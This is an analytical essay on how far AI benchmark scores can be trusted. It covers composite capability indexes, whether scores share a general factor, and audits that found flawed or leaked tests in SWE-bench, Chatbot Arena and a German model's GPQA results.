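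The choice of benchmarks also matters. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival composite, the Intelligence Index. In September 2026, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 and level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Lee ranked Astra above both. The composites agreed better in November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranked Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two. A lead of a few points on one composite is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

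### What an inflated score does to the index

A composite score should protect against benchmark artifacts, since a leaked answer key for one test won't help on the others. The amount of protection depends on those other tests.

Suppose a model would score 50% on each of ten tests, but leaked answers raise its score on one of them to 80%. Its simple average rises from 50% to 53%. If the ten tests have the same difficulty and slope, the leak distorts the logistic method's result just as much, because the best-fitting capability predicts 53% on every test. But the logistic method also gives the analyst a residual for each test, which is the actual score minus the predicted score. Here the residual is −3 points on nine tests and +27 on the leaked one.

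Now suppose the other nine tests are nearly saturated and the model scores 95% on each. The leaked test is the only hard one, and its score again rises from 50% to 80%. The table shows the effect of fitting the model's capability by least squares, with every slope set to 1 and the difficulties held fixed. "False gain" means the rise in capability the model would have needed to score 80% without the leak.

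| Score on the other nine tests | Simple average | Share of the false gain that enters the index | Residual on the leaked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% → 53% | 9% | +27 points |
| 95% | 90.5% → 93.5% | 89% | +3 points |

The saturated tests barely constrain the estimate. Their curves are so flat at this level that a much more capable model would score only three or four points higher. The fit can therefore account for the leaked score by raising the model's estimated capability, without fitting the saturated tests much worse. The simple average moves by three points in both cases. Giving more weight to hard tests lets the index keep measuring progress after easy tests saturate, but it also makes the index vulnerable to a leaked score when only one or two hard tests remain, as is common for the strongest models.

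A large residual can expose an artifact when the inflation affects one model on one test and several other tests still separate models at that model's level. If a test's answers have leaked to every model, the fit underestimates the test's difficulty and no model stands out. If a model's scores are inflated on all ten tests, its capability estimate rises to match and the residuals stay small.

A large residual may also reflect a real specialty. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues took these results as weak evidence that the developers had different priorities. Moderate residuals are common. Even on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for about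 81% of the variation on average. Testing models on new questions of the same kind would help distinguish a specialty from a leak.

Another problem is that near-duplicate tests can get too much weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding information.

To limit selective reporting, Epoch AI runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the model. Neither step addresses contamination. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, the index may understate how far those models trail the leading ones.

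### Does a point mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, like Celsius, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. In his view, the benchmarks can show roughly which model is better, but not by how much.

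Lewis's argument starts with the logistic curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Nothing about the models requires those distances. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that it fitted about as well, explaining 86.4% of the variation compared with 86.8% for the logistic curve.

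Lewis considers the choice between those curves fairly minor. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could relabel these 2, 4 and 8 and redraw each benchmark's curve to give the same scores. Every prediction would stay the same, but steady progress would become accelerating progress. Only the assumption of a shared shape rules out the relabelled version, and it is hard to say why chess puzzles, science questions and software repairs should all share one. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

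Another difficulty is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Both the ECI and the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, show faster progress from about 2024. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time.) This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because both measures may have sped up when testers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these models and many new reasoning tests appeared in 2024. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He suspects a similar change within METR's tasks, where longer tasks probably separate models more sharply than short ones.

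Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The slopes would also be steeper if the new benchmarks really do separate models more sharply and the index correctly accounts for that. Many older tests may have shallow estimated slopes simply because most of the models that took them scored near the top or bottom.

Even a perfect interval scale for benchmark performance would not solve the problem of construct validity. Lewis illustrates this with football, where sprint speed is easy to measure and helps a player, but running 10% faster does not make someone a 10% better footballer.

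### One axis or several

Some critics would replace the single number with several. Most people find the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can rank both people and models correctly on both tests. The Claudiness component suggests a milder version of the same problem among models. What a single number measures can also change over time. If several hard coding benchmarks are added to the index, a model that is strong at coding will rise partly because the index now measures something closer to coding ability.

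Separate scales require more data. Four scores aren't enough to place a model reliably on four scales, and when few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, very different sets of axes may fit equally well. Epoch AI compromises by publishing indexes for particular fields alongside the general one. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra was therefore behind in software engineering even though it led overall at the time. An analyst asking whether a jump in coding is genuine will learn more from the field indexes than from the general one.

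Many uses of the single scale don't depend on equal intervals. Checking whether a new model ranks higher across a broad set of tests requires only order, and Lewis accepts that the order roughly holds. Looking for suspicious residuals requires only that the fitted curves predict scores well. The scale also isn't completely arbitrary. Lewis calculates that the models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their original values, and he expects the broad upward trend to hold under most reasonable choices of curve.

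Claims about the rate of progress are harder to defend. Many users were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues estimated that the later step was possibly twice as large. They suggested that the discrepancy might arise because data on the early models are sparse, or because the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual. Lewis argues that the intervals between scores come from the modelling assumptions and so need not match anyone's impressions.

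An apparent acceleration may not be real, even if the intervals are accurate. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. If the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would still be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely when progress had accelerated as when it was steady. On the real data, the leading models improved an estimated 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues required for a detection.

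## Why benchmarks can agree for the wrong reasons

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Real ability could explain this, but so could the size and age of the models, the format of the tests, the range of subjects developers train for, and the choice of which models and results to publish.

### Size and release date

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Scores tend to rise with size along a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law. Any two tests will therefore appear to agree if the comparison includes both tiny and huge models.

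Kearns measured how much of the agreement can be explained by model size. The data covered 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its size, then took the residuals, which show whether each model did better or worse than usual for its size. The invented example below uses a straight line instead of a curve.

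| Model | Parameters | Logic score | Predicted | Residual | Dates score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 34 | 30 | +4 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| B | 1 billion | 26 | 30 | −4 | 37 | 40 | −3 |
| C | 10 billion | 54 | 50 | +4 | 57 | 60 | −3 |
| D | 10 billion | 46 | 50 | −4 | 63 | 60 | +3 |
| E | 100 billion | 74 | 70 | +4 | 83 | 80 | +3 |
| F | 100 billion | 66 | 70 | −4 | 77 | 80 | −3 |

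The raw scores put the models in almost the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the rank correlation for the residuals is only 0.33. A beats B on both tests and E beats F on both, but C beats D on logic and loses to it on dates.

In the real data, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement, but most of it remained. Some of the remainder may have other shared causes. The curves explained only 12% of the variation in scores on one task and 52% on the best-fitting one, so differences in training data, for example, could still raise a model's scores across tasks. The tasks also shared a format, since all 19 were multiple-choice.

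Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is mostly a proxy for model size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and replaces straight lines with S-curves, split most of that variation between two factors (41% and 36%). But the split seems to come more from the S-curves than from accounting for size, because a version with S-curves and without size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%).

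After the adjustment for size, 0.48 measures only whether a model that beats others of its size on one task also beats them on the rest. If larger models really are more capable, subtracting the effect of size removes real capability too, so 0.48 is not the "true" level of agreement.

Release date has a similar effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, coding, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. For these models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.82, and the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the average correlation fell to 0.71 and the component's share to 77%.

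All ten pairs of benchmarks still had positive correlations, so models that scored well for their release date on one test tended to do so on the others. This is better evidence of a common ability than the raw figures, though models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

### Format and grading

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 existing benchmarks, which came close to filling the kind of matrix that Campbell and Fiske recommended, although nobody designed today's benchmarks for that purpose. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 tested aspects of safety, such as social bias and whether a model refuses harmful requests.

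The researchers first removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the models ranked differently than in an established study, mainly because of how the tests handled answers. The instructions for one set of reading puzzles required a one-word answer, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. A model that followed the instructions could not get those questions right, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

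Desai and colleagues labelled each of the remaining 48 benchmarks with the concept it claims to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. When they excluded summarization, two benchmarks of the same capability agreed no more closely, on average, than two benchmarks of different capabilities. In particular, the rankings did not distinguish knowledge benchmarks from reasoning benchmarks.

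Individual answers showed the same pattern. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers for each pair of benchmarks, then predicted them using either one ability per model for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 when a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect large differences, since the improvement was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of needlessly refusing harmless ones. Checking a jump in reasoning against a knowledge benchmark may therefore add little more evidence than running a second reasoning benchmark.

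Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed more because they shared a format than because they tested the same concept. They sorted benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, short answers compared with a key, and free responses graded by a language model. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each added to the correlation between two benchmarks, and got coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two format categories, grading by a language model and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero (−0.058). Replacing the grader on four of the benchmarks barely changed this result. The gap between the coefficients was wider among models released from October 2024 onwards than among older ones.

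The 0.526 is weak evidence that a language-model grader would make a law test and a medical test agree, although the worry is reasonable. The benchmarks graded by a language model all concerned safety, mainly whether a model refuses a request. Dividing the benchmarks by grader was therefore nearly the same as dividing them into refusal tests and ability tests, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the test type.

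Their comparison of bias tests isolates the method effect better. A benchmark's score for gender bias agreed far more closely with its score for racial bias than with another benchmark's score for gender bias. If the tests measured what their names suggest, the two gender bias scores should have agreed. The average correlation was 0.72 higher when two scores shared a benchmark than when they shared a target, such as gender. Campbell and Fiske described the same pattern in schoolchildren's ratings of one another.

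A benchmark can also correlate with the wrong group of tests because it measures something other than what it is labelled as measuring. BBQ tests social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who reports better reasoning, and cites BBQ as evidence of less bias, may be reporting the same improvement twice.

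The study has limits that affect its main finding. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general dimension shared by most scores, and their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Knowledge and reasoning might separate more clearly among models of similar strength. Multiple-choice tests usually limited models to a few words, which may make a reasoning test more like a test of recall. The concept labels are broad, so safety benchmarks may agree weakly because "bias" covers several different things, not because the tests are bad. The study also left out multi-turn tasks, which include most tests of a model's ability to complete long tasks.

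### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why benchmarks still agree after an analyst has accounted for size, date and format. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Customers want all of them, so developers improve them all and the scores rise together.

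The gains can still be real under the contingent reading. A developer might hire lawyers to write legal training problems and doctors to write medical ones, and the model might really improve in both fields. But the improvement in law would then not be evidence for the improvement in medicine.

AI has produced examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook programs built for particular language tasks. For current models, Epoch AI treats the "Claudiness" component as weak evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic's focus on coding and computer work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which may be stronger evidence. They would have less reason to buy it if ability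 in one field carried over freely to others, though they might also buy it because each purchase helps in many fields.

A direct test would use a task that developers had not prepared for. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) attempts this with 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program played random games to the middle and kept the positions that had a single best move. Epoch AI keeps the game's name, the prompt and the models' transcripts secret. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models have improved at these puzzles even though their developers probably did not train them on the game. This is evidence of a genuine gain in capability, but training on the original game or similar ones may have helped.

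Epoch AI's second game test is based on the published board game Earthborne Rangers and requires planning over several hours of play. Early models scored well below an expert and did not improve with repeated play. Since GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have scored above the median human on average. The game's name is public, so developers could have prepared for it, which makes this result weaker evidence of transfer than a gain on the secret game.

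Rarely used programming languages provide another test. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, usually once in the popular language Go and once in Ada, which has far fewer examples online. The model can run the original program and read its documentation, and its version must produce identical output, including on hidden tests. Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well in the rarer languages. But the originals are open-source programs that the models have probably seen in training, and remembering a program's design helps in any language. Memory alone does not explain the results, though, because models rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some that they had.

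*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models on 80 problems in each of four languages that hardly anyone uses for real work. In Brainfuck, for instance, a program consists entirely of a few punctuation marks. The problems were short exercises, such as sorting a list, that models solve almost perfectly in ordinary languages. The models could run their programs before submitting them.

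| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Four unfamiliar languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (very high effort) | 78.2% | 75.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 11.3% |

Supporters of either reading can cite these results. Models within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified were up to 88 points apart in the unfamiliar languages, as the contingent reading would predict if developers had all prepared for the well-known test. Kimi K2.5 dropped from fourth place to last. Yet the overall order held up fairly well. Its rank correlation is 0.60 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.89 with Terminal-Bench, though six models are too few for precise estimates.

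The best models often avoided writing Brainfuck by writing Python programs that generated it. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 when given written advice to use the same strategy, but it solved 64 when given a small library of Python tools for building such programs. So skill in a familiar language did carry over to an unfamiliar one, at least for models that could build the tools or use them. This strategy works only where a problem can be turned into a Python program, so its success doesn't show whether a gain in coding will improve a model's advice on a contract.

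The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings, with considerable transfer between related tasks and an unknown amount between distant ones. Epoch AI suggests that a deep factor, if there is one, might reflect how long a model can reason coherently. It notes that its index was highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon until the time horizon saturated. But both measures rose steadily over the same years, and any two such series will be highly correlated.

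The two readings lead to different forecasts. Suppose a new model has gained ten points in each of nine fields, and a forecaster wants to predict its gain in an untested tenth. On the deep reading, the best guess is about ten points. On the contingent reading, the best guess is zero unless the developer worked on the tenth field. A forecaster who knows the developer didn't, and who finds the two readings equally likely, would expect a gain of five points on average, though neither reading predicts five.

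Epoch AI expects general progress in the longer term even in a contingent world, where developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, as long as they can keep paying for data and computing power. A forecaster who holds that view should watch how much developers spend and which fields they collect data for, because a cut in either could stop progress in one field while the others continue.

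### Which models and benchmarks get seen

Outsiders see only the models that developers release. Kearns notes that companies may hold back models that do badly in internal tests. This selection can make unrelated scores agree. Suppose a developer trains many candidate models whose coding and medical scores are unrelated, and releases only those that beat the previous release on both tests. Each release then scores higher than the last on both, so the rank correlation between the two tests among released models is exactly 1. Comparing models that different developers released at about the same time would help to expose this, because the rule doesn't force those models into the same order on both tests.

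The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. If a new test ranks a weak model above the leading ones, its maker may reasonably suspect an error and revise the questions. Some revisions will correct real faults, but others will remove evidence that the weak model is good at something and make the new test agree with the old ones.

Gaps in published scores narrow the evidence further. Krakauer's table contained only 246 of 546 possible scores, because early models have no scores on later benchmarks and developers stop reporting old benchmarks for new models. His 90% therefore describes five tests popular enough for half of the models to have results on all of them. Developers also have the most reason to prepare for popular tests. A general factor calculated from such tests might be much weaker in a random sample of useful tasks, but nobody has a list of useful tasks to sample from.

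Selection can also make agreement look too weak. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them. A person who hears mainly about those benchmarks would underestimate how far ability carries over from one test to another. An analyst can reduce both biases by choosing the comparison tests before seeing any scores.

### Is it like human intelligence?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, causes people's scores on different tests to agree, and psychologists have argued about it ever since. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that produces it. You can accept the first and reject the second. One rival theory holds that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores agree because any two tests share some of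 them. The deep reading of AI benchmarks claims that a single capacity produces the agreement, as psychological g does.

The statistical pattern among the models closely resembles the one among people. The first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation among people, compared with 77% among the models even after Krakauer removed the trend over time. The higher figure doesn't mean the models' intelligence is more general. The five benchmarks cover a much narrower range than a good set of human tests. The models are also a very different population, because a few companies build them, train them on overlapping text and tune them against known benchmarks. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their factor as achievement, which is closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

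Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialize. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, compared with 77% among seven from the following six months. With so few models, one or two unusual ones could produce the difference. Saturation could also contribute, since chance makes up more of the difference between scores near the maximum. The figure for later models is lower still, at 64%, but it comes from only four models and four tests.

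Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between skills is weaker. After subtracting the general factor, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain in some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, as these do, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one test requires low ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not the skills compete. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), which suggests two narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor.

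Human g is also supported by evidence beyond test scores, since it predicts educational attainment, job performance and even health. In addition, versions of g derived from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. A general factor in AI benchmarks would deserve similar confidence if it predicted how well models do work that benchmark makers did not design.

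## Headline results that failed on new tests

The most direct way to check a headline score is to write new questions of the same kind and test the models on them. Two early attempts produced different results.

In 2019, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old images usually scored slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. The original scores therefore overstated how accurate the models would be on new images, but generally did not overstate the gains between models. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that researchers had tuned their models to the old ones.

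In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new word problems in the style of GSM8K. The best models scored about the same on both. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, by up to 8 points. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more, so contamination was part of the cause. Because only some families did worse, ranking them by their GSM8K scores could also be misleading.

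### SWE-bench Verified

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve open-source Python projects. Each began as a real bug report that someone later fixed. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own repair. The repair counts if it passes a set of hidden tests, including some that failed before the original fix and others that already passed. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed those they thought unclear or unfair.

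Developers soon quoted SWE-bench Verified scores at almost every major launch. Then progress slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what the company found when it examined the remaining failures.

OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned. For example, the tests for one problem imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the report described. One report described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its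 tests checked fixes for three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the top score of 80.9% was already close to the most a model could score fairly. If the leading models were passing only sound problems, their failures on those problems fell from about 44 to about 14 during the six months of apparently slow progress, a large gain in capability that the flawed tests had hidden.

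OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 flawed problems that looked almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added such a setting around version 4.1. A model that remembers the original fix is thus more likely to pass a flawed test than one that works from the report alone.

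The two effects make the level of the headline score very hard to interpret. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%. It has solved 96% of the sound problems if all 400 are sound, but only 88% if it passed 31 flawed ones from memory.

To see how far such memories extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach as it went. All three models reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some reports. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a change. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI published examples but no count of remembered problems, so nobody can subtract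 the effect of memory from any model's score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Higher scores appeared anyway. Paul cites one of 93.9% in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. If OpenAI is right that 82 of the problems are flawed, a model can reach 93.9% only by passing more than 50 of them. It might have memorized the solutions or guessed what the maintainers would have wanted, or the auditors might have been too harsh about some problems.

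An earlier audit estimated that a much smaller share of the benchmark was invalid. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, even though it applied strict criteria to get an upper bound. OpenAI's count implies at least 16%. OpenAI had more reviewers for each problem, and so more chances to spot a fault, but even careful auditors evidently disagree about what makes a test unfair.

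Brand and Denain were right to rate the risk of contamination as high. Nearly half the problems come from Django, and half of all the problems date from 2020 or earlier, so models have had plenty of opportunity to learn the fixes. The benchmark is also narrow. The reviewers who helped build it estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the repairs within an hour. Even a valid score near 100% would have shown only that a model could make small repairs to well-known Python programs.

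### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic. When OpenAI ran the same memory probe on it, no model could reproduce a complete fix. On the 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates to July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, then a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were found to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

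The older benchmark had some of the same faults, such as tests that required unstated details and prompts that left out or contradicted what the tests checked. But SWE-bench Pro also had lax tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Errors from overly strict tests and lax tests can partly cancel in an average score, so a plausible average doesn't show that the individual results are right.

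By the audit's counts, the broken tasks could still explain only part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The engineers judged 482 of the 731 tasks sound and 249 broken. The first leading model passed 170 tasks, so it solved at most 35% of the sound ones. The later model passed 587. Even if it passed all 249 broken tasks, it must have solved at least 338 sound ones, or 70%.

| Share of tasks passed | Start | Eight months later |
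|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% |
| Sound tasks, by the engineers' count | at most 35% | at least 70% |
| Sound tasks, by the agents' count | at most 32% | at least 73% |

The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least doubled, so broken tasks can't account for all of the progress, though they may have distorted its rate.

Memorization might also have raised scores on SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it warned beside the model's score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic acknowledged in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorization checks had flagged some of the problems. The 80.3% score is also suspect because a model that passed every sound task and no others would score only 66% by the engineers' count, or 73% by the agents'. OpenAI has not published a list of the tasks it judged broken, so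 outsiders can't recalculate any model's score without them.

Paul reports that scores dropped from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but the models stayed in the same order. The 16-point drop does not measure how much the older benchmark exaggerated capability, because SWE-bench Pro is harder and includes broken tasks, many of which a model working only from the prompt will fail however capable it is. Passing a sound task does not guarantee a usable repair either, since a project's maintainers may still reject it.

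### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The second-place model was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The released version later joined the same ranking and came 32nd, so the problem came to light without anyone writing new questions to test for it.

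*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that private testing of many variants, as Meta did before this launch, gives large companies an unfair advantage. The Arena's operators replied that every developer could test models before release and that the Arena published scores only for released models. They added that the best of several variants might actually be better, and its higher score might not be due only to luck. They also said Meta should have made it clearer that the high-ranking version was customized.

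The reply is partly right about luck. If a developer picks the variant with the luckiest votes, its score will drift back down as new votes come in. But more votes will not remove an advantage in style, because the new voters like the same things as the old ones. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their direct comparisons. A variant that wins 64% of the votes against an otherwise identical one because its answers are warmer and longer would therefore score 100 points higher without being right more often. To detect this, a researcher would have to check the answers for correctness or hide the difference in style.

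Whether this is an artifact depends on what the score is used to claim. Voters liked the experimental version, so its score fairly measured its appeal in short conversations. Meta's advertisement was misleading because it used that score to promote a different model, and because many readers treat a high Arena rank as a sign of general ability.

### A leaked test inside a composite index

In July 2026, a German research consortium had to correct the report on its new model, Soofi S. The revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), explains how questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, got into the model's training data.

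Many benchmarks come with separate training questions, and developers commonly use them. The consortium collected the training questions of 25 benchmarks, rephrased them in English and German, and added the rephrased versions to the late stage of training, when a model learns from the best data. GPQA has no training questions. Its makers publish the whole test as a single file labeled "train" by default, and the consortium's software chose files by their labels, so it took the test questions for training questions. The consortium made the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which appear in the report's results.

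During this stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were tracking it and saw nothing odd. The score climbed gradually, and scores on other tests rose too, by 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. Droste and colleagues say that a sudden jump on one benchmark would have prompted them to investigate. Outsiders found the problem when they inspected the training data, which the consortium had made public.

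Agreement between tests misled the developers. The other scores rose for separate reasons, which made a real gain on GPQA look likely but did not rule out a leak. The effect was similar in size to the gains Spiesberger and colleagues had measured from reworded test items. Rephrased questions made up about 0.05% of the consortium's late-stage data, close to the rate in that experiment, although only some of them came from GPQA.

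Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano might have raised suspicion. The two models have the same architecture, so they differ mainly in their training data. Soofi S led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only 1.1 on the science and mathematics questions, and it trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. A lead much larger than the other scores would predict can be a sign of a leak. It would not have proved one, because Soofi S also led by about 17 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, where nobody has reported a leak.

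The leaked test also counts toward the report's Capability Index, which averages five results: code, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an English average and a German average. Each result is first converted to a percentage of the best model's result. The table applies this formula to the published scores, using two English programming tests for code. It ignores any smaller effect of GPQA through the English and German averages.

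| Treatment of GPQA Diamond | Soofi S | Qwen3.5 35B | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S at 43.4%, as first reported | 95.4 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| Soofi S at 32.3%, its earlier score | 91.0 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| GPQA removed for every model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 95.1 |

GPQA accounts for about two-thirds of Soofi S's lead over Nemotron on the index. The correct value is 91.0 if the whole rise on GPQA came from the leak, or between 91.0 and 95.4 if part of it was real.

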